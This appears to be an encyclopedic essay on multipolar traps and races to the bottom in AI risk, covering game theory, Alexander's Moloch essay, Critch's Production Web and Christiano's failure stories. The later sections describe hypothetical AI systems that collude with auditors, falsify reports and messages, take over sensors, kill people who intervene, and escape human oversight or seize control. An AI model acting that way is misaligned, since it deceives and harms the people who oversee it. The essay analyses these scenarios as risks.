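# Multipolar traps and races to the bottom in slow AI catastrophe narratives

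## What a multipolar trap is

In a multipolar trap, several independent actors each make the choice that is best for them individually, but the result is worse for all of them than if they had cooperated, and none can escape it alone. Writers on AI risk use the idea to explain how a catastrophe could happen without anyone intending harm. In their accounts, companies or states automate more and drop safeguards because their rivals do, which leads to an outcome none of them wanted. Safeguards here are practices that lower risk but take time or money, such as human review, testing before release or a delay.

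Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, used "multipolar trap" to mean a competition that rewards the players for sacrificing something else they value. The word "multipolar" comes from international relations, where it describes a world with several great powers. In writing on AI, its usual opposite is "singleton", which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level.

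### Two firms and one safeguard

Suppose two firms sell AI systems that screen loan applications, and each must decide whether to keep paying people to check its system's decisions. If both keep human review, each earns 10. If only one drops it, that firm lowers its costs, takes customers from its rival and earns 12, while the rival earns 4. If both drop it, neither gains an advantage over the other, errors drive some customers away from such systems, and each earns 6.

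| | Firm B keeps review | Firm B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps review | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 12 |
| Firm A drops review | A earns 12, B earns 4 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

If firm B keeps review, firm A earns 10 by keeping it too and 12 by dropping it. If B drops review, A earns 4 by keeping it and 6 by dropping it. A earns 2 more by dropping review in both cases, so dropping it is a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice for an actor whatever the others do. B faces the same payoffs and also drops review. Each firm then earns 6, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept review.

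Game theorists call a game with this order of payoffs a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two arrested robbers and a prosecutor who offers each freedom for testifying against the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in 1950 to see whether people would settle into an equilibrium as now usually defined, meaning a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. In the example, "both keep" is not an equilibrium, because either firm can go from 10 to 12 by dropping its reviewers. "One keeps, one drops" is not an equilibrium either, because the firm that still has reviewers can go from 4 to 6 by dropping them. "Both drop" is an equilibrium, because a firm that brought its reviewers back alone would fall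 from 6 to 4. The only equilibrium is the outcome with the lowest combined earnings, 12 against a possible 20.

The total falls because of an externality, a gain or loss that an action causes for someone other than the one who acts. Whatever its rival is doing, a firm that drops review gains 2 and makes the rival lose 6, but it considers only its own gain. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses a narrower definition from economics, in which the gain or loss falls on a third party with no direct part in the activity. The example also has third parties, the applicants whom an unchecked system wrongly turns down, but the table leaves out their losses. A trap is bad for its players by definition, but whether it is bad for the world also depends on how it affects everyone else. Two petrol stations that undercut each other's prices, for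 example, are in a prisoner's dilemma, and drivers benefit from the lower prices.

### When the problem is trust

If enough customers will pay for a reviewed product when they can get one, a firm that drops review alone might earn 9 instead of 12, with the other payoffs unchanged. A then does better to keep review if B keeps it (10 against 9) and to drop it if B drops it (6 against 4). Neither choice is dominant any longer, and there are two equilibria, "both keep" and "both drop". This game is called a stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a deer only if each stays at his post, though any of them could run off after a hare.

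A firm that is certain its rival will keep review does best to drop it in the prisoner's dilemma, where doing so earns 12, but to keep it in the stag hunt. In the stag hunt, a firm drops review only if it doubts that its rival will keep it. If A thinks B will keep review with probability p, A can expect 4 + 6p from keeping it and 6 + 3p from dropping it, so keeping it is better only if p is above two thirds. A firm that thinks its rival is equally likely to do either will therefore drop review. Skyrms (2004), in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, gives a version in which a shared stag is worth 4, a hare 3 and a lone stag hunt nothing, so a hunter needs to be more than 75 percent sure that the other will hunt stag. Skyrms describes rational players as pulled between mutual benefit and personal risk.

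What could help depends on which game the actors are in. Credible assurance that others will cooperate is enough in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma assurance alone makes cheating more attractive, so the payoffs have to change.

Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and Skyrms's method for showing this also applies to the two firms. Suppose that after each year there is a 60 percent chance the competition continues for another, and that the payoff for dropping review alone is again 12. Each firm follows one of two policies: drop review from the start, or keep it until the rival drops it and then drop it for good. If both firms follow the second policy, each can expect a total of 25 over the life of the competition. A firm that drops review at once against such a rival gets 12 in the first year and 6 in each later year, for an expected total of 21. If both drop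 review at once, each expects 15, while a firm that starts by keeping review against a rival that drops it expects 13. Each firm therefore does best by matching its rival's policy, which makes the repeated game a stag hunt. With these payoffs, this is true whenever the chance of another year is above one third.

A forum post, *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, turns this into practical questions about any apparent dilemma, such as whether it repeats, whether reputation could weed out bad actors, and whether contracts could reward cooperation. For AI, the answers are often less comforting than the arithmetic. A firm can retaliate only against what it sees, and an outsider can hardly tell whether a rival's reviewers read what they approve. Retaliation also requires another round. If competitors expect the first to reach some capability to take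 the market permanently, another round becomes less likely and they face a one-shot dilemma again.

### From two firms to many

Suppose the industry has ten firms, each earning 10 while all of them keep review. A firm that drops review saves 3, but the resulting errors cost every firm, including itself, 1 in lost public trust. Dropping review therefore gains the firm 2 whatever the others do, and costs the other nine a total of 9. The first firm to drop it earns 12. Once three firms have dropped it, those three earn 10 again. Once four or more have, every firm earns less than it did at the start, yet any firm that restored review alone would lose another 2. When all ten have dropped it, each earns 3.

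A multipolar trap is a race to the bottom when each actor in turn gives up a standard to match its rivals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes this sequence for safety testing. One company cuts its testing to release sooner, which improves its expected position and worsens everyone else's. The others then make the same cut. All of them end up with less safety work than they would have preferred and in roughly the same relative positions as before.

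Larger groups generally find this harder to stop. If the same damage of 10 is spread over a hundred firms, a firm that drops review loses only 0.1 from the damage it causes, so its private gain rises from 2 to 2.9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the same reasoning for public goods, but also cites a dissent from Brennan and Brooks, who argue that the incentive to defect depends on how many others cooperate, not on the size of the group. Members of a larger group also have less reason to trust that everyone else will cooperate. If a stag hunt needs all ten hunters, and each of the other nine is independently 90 percent likely to stay at his post, the chance that all nine stay is 39 percent. Skyrms finds the point in Hume, who thought two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow but a thousand could not.

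### The conditions for a trap

People apply the word "trap" to competition of all kinds. A claim that some situation is a multipolar trap holds up only if it meets five conditions:

1. There are several independent actors. Two quarrelling departments of one firm do not count, because a chief executive can settle the matter.
2. Each actor gains privately by defecting, which here means giving up the restraint in question.
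3. The loss is shared: each actor is worse off when all defect than when all hold back.
4. No actor has a way out alone, because one that returns to restraint while the others do not will do worse still.
5. No authority can bind them all, whether a regulator, a court or a contract that someone will enforce.

In a stag hunt, actors gain privately from defecting only while they expect one another to defect. Firms in the bad equilibrium, where all defect, are in a trap, but they would escape it if they came to expect one another to cooperate.

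The drug industry is not a multipolar trap, even though companies compete hard to reach the market first and trials are slow and expensive. Grey and Segerie point out that firms rarely cut their testing to keep up with rivals. A regulator must approve a drug before anyone can sell it, courts can impose enormous damages afterwards, and doctors and insurers prefer medicines with a good safety record. The case therefore fails the condition that no authority can bind the actors. It probably also fails the condition of private gain, since a firm that skips its trials cannot sell its drug. Drug companies still cause harm. The same paper cites the marketing of OxyContin by a company that knew the drug was addictive, but a firm can make that kind of choice without pressure from rivals. Grey and Segerie wrote in 2025 that AI development lacked comparable approval rules and liability.

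Sometimes it is unclear whether the private gain exists at all. The phrase "race to the bottom" owes much of its fame to such a dispute over American company law, which Romano (2014) recounts in *The Market for Corporate Law Redux*. A company in the United States may incorporate in any state, wherever it does business, and states earn fees from incorporation. William Cary argued in 1974 that managers choose the state whose law favours them over shareholders, so states compete in a "race for the bottom". Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that bad law would lower a company's share price and raise its cost of capital, which could lead to a takeover in which the managers lose their jobs. Competition would then push states towards better law. Romano reads the evidence as favouring Winter's view, and concludes that the competition has, on the whole, made shareholders better off.

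Winter's argument works because investors bear the loss, can see it, and can sell their shares. Romano herself notes that company law has no significant spillovers onto outsiders. The argument does not cover losses that fall on outsiders with no shares to sell, such as rejected loan applicants, or losses that investors may not notice for years.

### Slow catastrophe and sudden takeover

The best-known accounts of AI catastrophe describe a sudden takeover by one very capable system with goals of its own. A slow catastrophe is a lasting loss of human control or welfare that builds up through many small changes, with no single decisive event. In Chin's comparison, sudden loss of control involves a single agent and a linear chain of causes, from a superintelligent system through the weapons it makes to human extinction. Gradual loss of control is unintentional and involves many agents whose actions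 feed back on one another. Chin's example is AI displacing human workers until people can no longer pay for what they need and lose their autonomy.

Grey and Segerie similarly distinguish "decisive" from "accumulative" risks. In their accumulative cases, each choice makes business sense. A news organisation short of money uses AI to write articles, platforms filter content by algorithm, and researchers speed up their papers with AI tools. As these choices add up, checking what is true eventually takes more effort than most people can manage.

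The line between decisive and gradual catastrophes is blurry. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped wipe almost a trillion dollars off American share prices in under half an hour, before the market recovered. Grey and Segerie treat this "flash crash" as a small example of a decisive failure. Chin treats it as a precedent for gradual loss of control, because the move to automated trading had taken years. Both descriptions fit, and the choice between them depends on when the writer starts the story. Multipolar traps can also make a sudden takeover more likely, because a race that cuts testing time raises the chance that someone releases a system capable of one. In a slow catastrophe, though, the accumulated results of the competition are themselves the disaster.

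Delay makes such a trap hard to notice. In the ten-firm example, if public trust takes five years to erode, a firm that drops review saves 3 and loses nothing during that time. If all ten drop it, each earns 13, which is more than they ever earned with reviewers, and their accounts look like those of an industry that has become more productive. When the loss arrives, each firm's earnings fall to 3, and its own decision accounts for only a tenth of the damage.

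A trap can also be hard to notice when its harm is spread over many small steps, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a puzzle by Warren Quinn. A person wears a device that passes electric current through the body, and each day for ten years may turn it up one setting in return for a thousand dollars. Nobody can feel the difference between one setting and the next, so taking the money seems sensible every time. At the end, the pain is so bad that the person would give up all the money to return to the first setting. The person makes this mistake without facing any rival, so even firms that coordinated perfectly could do the same, approving one imperceptible step after another.

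Dependence on AI then makes the steps hard to reverse. Grey and Segerie argue that people who delegate a task to AI lose the skill to do it, and with it the ability to recognise when the AI is wrong. If firms all agreed to bring back human review after ten years without it, they would first have to find people who still knew how to do it.

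## Scott Alexander's essay on Moloch (2014)

Alexander published *Meditations on Moloch* on 30 July 2014 on his blog, Slate Star Codex. The name comes from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", which portrays modern civilisation as Moloch, an ancient god to whom worshippers sacrificed their children. Alexander uses Moloch to mean competition that destroys what the competitors value. He thinks capitalism, a common reading of Ginsberg's Moloch, is a big part of it but not the whole, because he finds the same pattern among governments, scientists and cancer cells.

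### What the demon is for

Alexander begins the essay with a puzzle about blame, taken from a comic exchange in the *Principia Discordia*, a joke scripture. A man complains to a goddess that people everywhere are hurting one another. She asks what is wrong with that if it is what they want. He protests that nobody wants it and everybody hates it, and she tells him that they should stop, then.

The participants do not stop even though they all hate the system, so something must keep it going. Alexander metaphorically calls this "Moloch". Personifying the system makes it easier to notice that it has no will of its own. Nobody runs it, and removing any one participant would change nothing.

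He illustrates this with an imaginary country that has two rules. Everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks a rule, criticises one or fails to enforce one. As long as citizens expect one another to obey, they all obey, even those who hate the rules most. This is closer to a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma, because a citizen who was sure everyone else had stopped would gladly stop too.

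### A thousand fish farms on one lake

The essay's fish-farm example is a true prisoner's dilemma. Its figures are in Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017), a critique of libertarianism that Alexander wrote about five years before reposting it.

A thousand competing companies each own a fish farm on the same lake. Each farm makes $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste lowers the earnings of every farm, including its own, by $1 a month, so when all thousand pollute, nobody makes any money. A filter that removes one farm's waste costs $300 a month to run. If every farm installs one, each makes $700.

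Then a farmer called Steve switches his filter off. He saves $300, loses $1 to his own waste and makes $999, while everyone else drops to $699. The others notice his higher profit and start to disconnect their filters.

| Farms without a filter | Monthly profit without a filter | Monthly profit with a filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $700 |
| 1 | $999 | $699 |
| 300 | $700 | $400 |
| 400 | $600 | $300 |
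| 1,000 | $0 | – |

A farmer who switches off their filter gains $299 a month however many others have done the same, so switching off is a dominant strategy, but it costs the other farms a combined $999 a month. Once more than 300 farms pollute, even the polluters earn less than they would if everyone filtered. If every farm were polluting, a farmer who reconnected alone would go from earning nothing to losing $299 a month.

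When 400 farms have disconnected their filters, Steve proposes a Filter Pact. Everyone signs except Mike, who now makes $999 while the others make $699, and the signatories begin to drop out. Each farmer prefers a pact to no pact, but would rather be the only one who doesn't sign. Dividing the lake into private plots does not help because waste drifts across the boundaries, which is why Alexander chose fish farming as the example. The FAQ's remedy is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten force against anyone who runs a farm without a filter.

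### From fourteen examples to one rule

The essay's fourteen examples, including the fish farm, work in different ways. In some, rivals can see a better outcome, but any one of them who moves towards it alone loses. For example, countries keep armies because their neighbours do. Parents take a second job to outbid other parents for houses near good schools, although each family would get the same house if they all gave up the extra income.

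In other examples, change happens through selection, without anyone changing their mind. Rats reach an island full of food and spend their spare time making art, until the population hits the island's limit of ten thousand. From then on, rats that use the time to look for food survive slightly more often than artists do. After enough generations, there is no art left, even if no artist ever gave it up. Alexander uses the same reasoning to explain why farming displaced hunting and gathering and how tumours grow.

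Other examples are institutions that waste effort without ruining anyone. If only one scientist adopts stricter statistics, that scientist publishes fewer striking results. In the polls Alexander cites, only 9 percent of Americans like Congress, but 62 percent of those who can name their own representative approve of that person. Each member therefore does well by serving one district at the country's expense.

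He draws a single rule from all of this. Competitors are trying to maximize some quantity, such as profit, votes or surviving offspring, and a chance comes up to get more of it by sacrificing something else they value. Those who take the chance prosper, and those who refuse fall behind or die out. Once every survivor has taken it, their relative positions are roughly what they were before, but they have all lost what they sacrificed. The process repeats with each new chance and ends only when they have nothing left to trade.

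The rule can hold even when no one is greedy. A factory owner who would like to pay his workers more has to raise his prices, and if his rivals do not raise theirs, he goes bankrupt and a less generous owner takes his customers. But the rule applies only when giving up the value brings a competitive advantage, and often it does not.

### Four restraints, and how technology weakens them

If competition always worked like this, everyone would already be living at subsistence. Alexander names four things that prevent it: excess resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and citizens, and coordination. He expects technology to weaken all four.

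Alexander thinks people today are living through a temporary period of surplus, in which they can pursue art, philosophy and love without being outcompeted by those who give them up. He compares it to the period after a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, when the animals that find it have plenty to eat until their numbers catch up with the food. Slow human reproduction helps to prolong the surplus. Digital minds, if people learn to make them, could very quickly copy themselves onto every available computer, which would end it.

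Physical limits make some cruelty unprofitable. A slave owner who withholds food and sleep gets less work out of his slaves. Alexander, citing the historian John Moes, adds that ancient owners often paid their slaves or let them buy their freedom, because an owner can hardly tell whether a skilled worker is trying hard. Drugs that reduce the need for sleep and satellite tracking of runaways would weaken these limits, and a robot that needs no rest would remove them.

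The third restraint is the most relevant to slow catastrophe. An Ethiopian coffee plantation competing to survive still has to grow coffee that Americans will buy and offer terms that Ethiopian workers will accept, so competition serves some human values as a by-product. This stops if the plantation finds a pesticide that harms customers without their knowledge, if five people apply for every job, or if a machine picks coffee better and more cheaply than people can. If machines could do all work better and more cheaply, people would have nothing to sell and, without wages, could not be customers either. Firms could then keep competing while serving hardly any humans. Alexander allows for exceptions, such as a few people who own the robots or a very generous welfare state. He thinks elections can fail in a similar way, because better propaganda lets politicians win votes without governing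 well.

Coordination, the last restraint, consists of an agreement and a way to enforce it. Governments, guilds, religions and groups of students who shun cheats all have both. But the people who run these bodies compete for jobs and status, so the bodies can fall into traps of their own. Technology helps people organise, but it also creates markets that no authority can trace. A superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, would have more power than everyone trying to restrain it.

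So far, technology has mostly had the opposite effect. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a long reply on the blog Nintil, points out that the Industrial Revolution freed people from the trap the rats are in, and that fertility in advanced economies has fallen below two children per woman. Alexander could accept this history, since he regards the present as an age of plenty. His forecast that this age will end depends on minds that can multiply as fast as software and on machines that replace human workers entirely, so past experience is a poor test of it.

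### One authority over everything

Governments end many traps within their borders, but Alexander worries more about competition between countries. Suppose a country keeps commerce under control, bans research on biological weapons and builds no advanced AI, while its neighbours do the reverse. It can lose to them, imitate them, or spend a growing share of its wealth on keeping them out. He sees some merit in monarchy, because a ruler who has won every competition has no rival to appease, but he concedes that the ruler's whims may be terrible. Real monarchs also face rival countries, so only an authority over everyone could end the competition for good.

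Alexander finds a possible way out of multipolar traps in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Humans may build machines smarter than themselves, and those machines could design still smarter ones, so quickly that one system gets far ahead of the rest of the world and can permanently suppress all competition. If that system shared human values, it could let those values flourish without having to compete. Alexander calls it a Gardener, because he sees a garden as the opposite of a trap; Bostrom would call it a singleton. The alternatives Alexander foresees are a superintelligence that pursues a worthless goal, such as making paper clips, and an endless contest among digital minds that delete any part of themselves that does not help them compete, perhaps even consciousness.

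The plan works only if one system pulls ahead of all the others and its builders succeed in giving it human values. Alexander writes that several competing systems would leave humanity "super-doomed". If the builders are racing others, they face the same competitive pressure that the Gardener is meant to remove.

### How often cooperation holds

Nintil argues that the essay assumes almost complete selfishness, and that lowering the figure from 100 percent to 95 would make its conclusions far less bleak. To test this on the fish farm example, suppose a farmer counts each dollar another farmer loses as a 5-cent loss to himself. Switching off his filter still gains him $299, and he counts the $999 of damage to others as only about $50, so he switches it off. He would have to count each dollar as about 30 cents before he kept it running. A little concern for others is therefore not enough to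 keep his filter on, though it could be enough in a trap where a small private gain does enormous damage.

Nintil's reply is stronger on how people actually behave. It cites Khadjavi and Lange (2013), who found that even real prisoners often cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, and notes that most dealings between people repeat. It argues that in the country with the electric shocks, someone would eventually tell their family over dinner that the rules are absurd. Relatives would not kill one another for saying so, and the agreement to stop would spread from household to household. This is a good answer to a stag hunt, but the fish farmers already know that they would all be better off with filters, and each would still gain $299 by cheating.

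Rival firms sometimes stop competing as well. PayPal and Elon Musk's X.com competed until their staff were exhausted, and in March 2000 they agreed to merge on equal terms because both feared a crash in technology shares. Nintil counts this as a defeat for Moloch, but a merger ends a trap by turning two actors into one, which is Alexander's own remedy on a small scale. Nintil reads Wheeler (2001) and Prakash and Potoski (2006) as finding no race to the bottom between governments in air pollution or environmental certification, and Olney (2013) as finding some evidence of one in employment protection. This mixed record counts against Alexander's suggestion that competition between jurisdictions reliably strips away taxes and rules. Nintil accepts his account of education and part of his account of science.

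Nintil proposes a conditional contract for the fish farm example. Every farmer promises to run a filter, the promise binds only if all thousand sign, and a court fines anyone who breaks it. Each farmer then chooses between signing and earning $700 a month, or refusing and earning nothing.

The contract depends on a threat that the farmers might not carry out. If one farmer refuses to sign, the other 999 would each make $699 under a new contract among themselves and nothing without one. They would therefore have good reason to sign the new contract, and the holdout would make $999. A farmer who expects this will refuse from the start. Nintil does consider a farmer who demands payment for his signature, and would have the courts decide whether he had any right to pollute.

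Alexander had already answered the general objection in his FAQ. To the suggestion that the farmers would agree voluntarily, Slate Star Codex replies with the northern cod fishery in Canada. Environmentalists warned that it would collapse, but no one wanted to fish less while competitors took up the slack, and it did collapse. According to the FAQ, fisheries with government quotas have done much better. The FAQ also considers private associations that set rules, collect dues and punish members who disobey, and concludes that they simply reinvent government. (In 2017 Alexander wrote that the FAQ no longer completely reflected his views, though he did not think any of it outright false.)

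Nintil rejects the comparison with government, arguing that a court enforcing one agreement has a small, specific task, while a state claims authority over nearly everything. Both writers want the farmers to have an agreement and an outsider who can punish cheats, but they disagree about how far the outsider's power should reach. The followers of Garrett Hardin and Elinor Ostrom are divided over the same question about shared resources. Nintil would prefer many overlapping institutions, each responsible for its own lake or city, to a single superintelligence. Nintil leaves self-copying digital minds and a hostile superintelligence as unsolved problems, arguing only that people are mostly safe until they arrive.

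### Moloch and Stalin

Alexander describes politics as a trade-off between central control, which risks a Stalin, and its absence, which leaves people stuck in every multipolar trap. He calls the choice a really hard problem. Carlsmith (2024), in *When "yang" goes wrong*, observes that Alexander has nonetheless chosen central control by the end of his essay, because a writer who wants a Gardener over the whole universe "will risk Stalin, at least substantially".

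Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk and shares much of the worry, examines how fear of competition produces a wish for control. If someone believes that evolution, markets and unplanned order all reward power at the expense of goodness, they have little left to trust except a will like their own. He finds the same tendency in Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued that humanity's only hope is for someone to use AI to stop everyone else from building a version that kills them. Yudkowsky's example, which he does not seriously recommend, is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. Carlsmith asks what else a group with that much power could do.

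Alexander also points out that people fear an AI that wants to rule the universe, and then propose that something with human values should rule it instead. This treats the AI's values as the problem, rather than its desire for total control. Checks and balances, individual rights and open societies grew partly from experience with rulers who gained too much power, and Alexander's Gardener would be harder to correct than any such ruler. Human tyrants die, quarrel with rivals and face revolts, but a system that can permanently suppress all competition has none of these weaknesses, so nobody could correct its values if its makers got them slightly wrong.

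Carlsmith still does not oppose control in general. He thinks it should be illegal to build biological weapons in a basement, and that if the same reasoning applies to AI, people should accept the consequence. But he objects to settling the matter by temperament when so much of it is empirical, including how large a disadvantage decency is and whether minds more intelligent than humans would coordinate better than humans do. Yudkowsky, for one, expects sufficiently rational agents to avoid multipolar traps. If decency is only a small disadvantage to a competitor, measures much weaker than a universal ruler might protect it. Alexander's general rule does not settle how large the disadvantage is, since it gives the direction of the pressure but not its strength.

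### What the name clarifies and hides

The name is now used well beyond the blog, including in "Moloch's Bargain", an experiment with competing language models. It is useful partly because it discourages people from blaming each other. Replacing a factory owner who pays low wages should help if he is a villain, but if he is in a trap, his replacement will soon pay the same wages, and reformers need to change the conditions for the whole industry.

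*Meditations on Mot*, a dialogue between two friends, concedes this advantage but questions the rest of the metaphor. Carl blames the world's suffering on Mot, a Canaanite god who stands for missing technology. Allen objects that no single force holds technology back; people start without technology, and inventing it is hard. Carl replies that the same is true of coordination. Liberal democracy and the limited liability company took as much inventing as the steam engine, and good institutions need years of negotiation and repair. Imagining the problem as a demon suggests that someone could kill it with one blow, which may help explain why Alexander's solution is a single all-powerful Gardener. Carl would keep Moloch as a rallying cry but not as an explanation for why things happen.

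A reader who commented on the dialogue thought the comparison went too far, because how people coordinate determines which technologies they build. That is a fair reason to treat coordination as the more basic problem, but it doesn't show that there is only one enemy. In a post about the essay called *Moloch*, Stuart Armstrong said that the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, might study the subject under a duller title, such as "how to avoid stable value-losing civilization attractors". That title is less rousing, but it describes a process and leaves open how many causes it has.

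Nintil separates four problems that the essay groups under the name Moloch: ignorance, irrationality, human biology and bad incentives. These call for different remedies. In an auction for a dollar where the runner-up also has to pay, the bidding can climb to ten dollars. Explaining the rules beforehand is enough to keep people out of the auction, but explaining the problem to the fish farmers will not clean up their lake.

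Blaming Moloch can also obscure the fact that some people like things as they are. Alexander lists corporate subsidies among the outcomes that nobody defends on principle, and Nintil answers that the companies receiving them, and their employees, want them very much. Likewise, some sweatshop owners may not care about their workers, yet they could still repeat Alexander's claim that fierce enough competition leaves no one any choice about business practices. One rough test is whether a firm that blames its rivals for a practice would accept a rule binding itself and all of them. A firm in a real trap would gain from such a rule, so if it lobbies against every version, competition is probably not its only reason for the practice.

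## Andrew Critch's story of fully automated companies (2021)

Unlike Alexander's essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes several chains of events leading from today's companies to a catastrophe. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, imagines futures in which AI leads to human extinction although no single person, company or machine is the cause. Most of them are versions of one story, the Production Web.

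### From management software to extinction

The story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build management assistants, which analyse a firm's cash flows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can also direct staff and settle disputes, so they let it do both. They get better results with less work, but the firm no longer has a person who understands each decision before it takes effect.

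Firms that keep human managers fall behind. To survive, they automate management too, some even replacing their chief executive, without being able to wait and see how the early adopters fare.

Automated firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities then trade more and more with one another, because they can close deals faster. Manufacturers join them with robots that can build almost anything, given materials, a site, some 3D printers and electricity. Within a few years, most of these firms have replaced all their workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages. The group can now operate without outside input, so neither a strike nor a boycott would stop it. This removes one of Alexander's four restraints, the need to please customers and workers.

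Next, the firms become too fast to oversee. Banks run by humans slow them down, so they switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail. Regulators cannot work out how the firms produce so much so cheaply. Even board members cannot tell whether their own companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. A lawsuit would probably fail, because competition law focuses on harm to consumers, and consumers are enjoying plentiful cheap goods.

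By the time people are sure that the firms' goals conflict with human survival, the factories are everywhere, well defended and necessary for daily life. The firms no longer need to keep people happy. Although no one ever decides to kill humans, the firms gradually use up or destroy the arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen that humans need and machines do not, until humans can no longer survive.

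*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale AI risks, retells the story and traces it to two competitive pressures. A firm gains speed by automating its own work, and gains more by dealing with other automated firms. If a human approval takes two days, software takes five minutes, and a deal needs approval from both sides, then automating cuts the time for a deal from four days to about two when the partner has not automated, and from about two days to ten minutes when it has. The advantage of automating therefore grows as others automate, whereas a farmer on Alexander's lake gained $299 by switching off a filter no matter how many others had done so.

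In this version, the companies' goals are a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which the software learned by imitating business leaders. Life improves in almost every country for a while, and the few companies that keep human workers on principle soon fail. The ending is also less certain. People might agree to shut the companies down and then face decades of hardship and possibly famine, or they might end up at war with the companies or die out before agreeing on anything. Critch and Russell compare people's dependence on the companies to that of ants that feed on acacia trees until they can digest nothing else, and then have to protect the trees.

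They proposed regulation and cited food regulation as a precedent. Nobody notices a little lead in one meal, but it builds up over time and can damage mental health, so a regulator tests food on everyone's behalf. They wrote that the United States had no comparable regulator for algorithms.

### A pattern that survives a change of cast

Critch calls the pattern behind the story a robust agent-agnostic process. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead or follow without changing where the group ends up. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to persuade one member to leave it.

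Critch rewrites the Production Web several times, changing who does what:

| Version | What firms automate | Why nobody stops them |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Management first, then engineering | Digital currencies leave auditors no paper trail |
| 1b | Engineering first, then management | As in 1a |
| 1c | Management first, as in 1a | Banks automate too, and countries loosen their rules to attract firms |
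| 1d | Deal-making, by organisations that run on software | Free goods and favourable news keep the public content |

Version 1c contains a race to the bottom between countries. Governments demand detailed reports from the automated firms, but some countries attract the firms by asking for less, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then relax their rules or lose influence. Version 1d takes little more than a year. By the end of the twelfth month, robots are building 100,000 free houses a day, and hardly anyone wants to stop them.

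Critch applies the same idea to war. Two countries use AI to monitor each other's weapons, and each threatens to annihilate the other if attacked. In one version the system retaliates automatically, and in another it alerts officers who have orders to retaliate. In both versions, a false alarm destroys everyone. Involving the officers does not help, because the policy of deterrence has already determined what they will do.

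A control loop keeps such a process going by correcting departures from its course. In the Production Web, this loop is competition, which eliminates slower ways of producing things, including human labour. Reforming one company therefore changes little, because another takes over its role. Critch thinks it is worth giving AI systems strong preferences against harming humanity, but he also wants to reduce the competitive pressure. He does not think all such processes are bad. For example, he supports a proposal by Clark and Hadfield for market-like competition to find better ways of regulating AI.

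The idea is close to Moloch, and some of Critch's colleagues told him so. He also credits Alexander with an earlier description of companies that trade without humans, the "ascended economy". Critch adds the claim that different actors can carry out the steps without changing the result.

The four versions illustrate this claim but are not evidence for it, since Critch wrote them all to end the same way. They all assume that whenever one firm holds back, a faster one replaces it. One reader considered the post among the most important on AI risk but doubted this assumption, because large firms can stay inefficient for years and customers can turn against automation. The number of actors who could fill a role also matters. Thousands of firms can buy management software, so stopping one achieves little. But only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and stopping one of those could slow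 everyone down.

### Christiano's two stories

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has written two stories of his own. He calls an AI system aligned if it is trying to do what the people it works for want.

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two ways things could go wrong. In the first, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", AI makes people much better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. Software can learn by trial and error what will persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for her would help create the society Bob wants. As such systems make more decisions, companies chase measured profit by manipulating customers and regulators. Any country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily.

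In the second, which he calls "going out with a bang", training produces some systems that seek influence for its own sake. They behave well as long as doing so gains them more influence. Then a war or natural disaster sets off so many automation failures at once that people cannot recover, and the systems stop cooperating.

The second story, Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), followed soon after Critch's post, and Christiano describes the two as similar in many ways. Factories, investment funds and armies run on AI that people no longer understand, so they judge it by results. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report nonexistent revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt the messages coming out of it so that all seems well.

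Engineers respond with more cameras, more audits and penalties for frauds discovered later. These measures work for a while, but the monitoring system becomes as hard to understand as everything else. People could still shut the machines down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. Eventually the machines take control of the sensors, make them show good results permanently, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

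Competition keeps people from stopping in this story as well, but Christiano attributes the disaster to the machines themselves. He says they are all misaligned, because each pursues whatever people will later judge to be good, whether or not it is. The word "outer" in the title refers to this kind of failure, in which training rewards the wrong thing and the system pursues it. Christiano does not present the story as his main forecast, and he made alignment harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expects.

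### Where a firm would act against its owners

Christiano objects that the Production Web leaves out the crucial step, the point at which a firm would start using its resources against its shareholders. He argues that competition explains why the firms produce so much, but not why their owners stop benefiting. A firm whose AI really served its shareholders would also automate, trade with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as possible, but the shareholders would receive the proceeds. He asks why an automated chief executive would not explain the danger to its board. If oxygen were running out, it should work as hard to secure air for its owners as to secure electricity for its factories.

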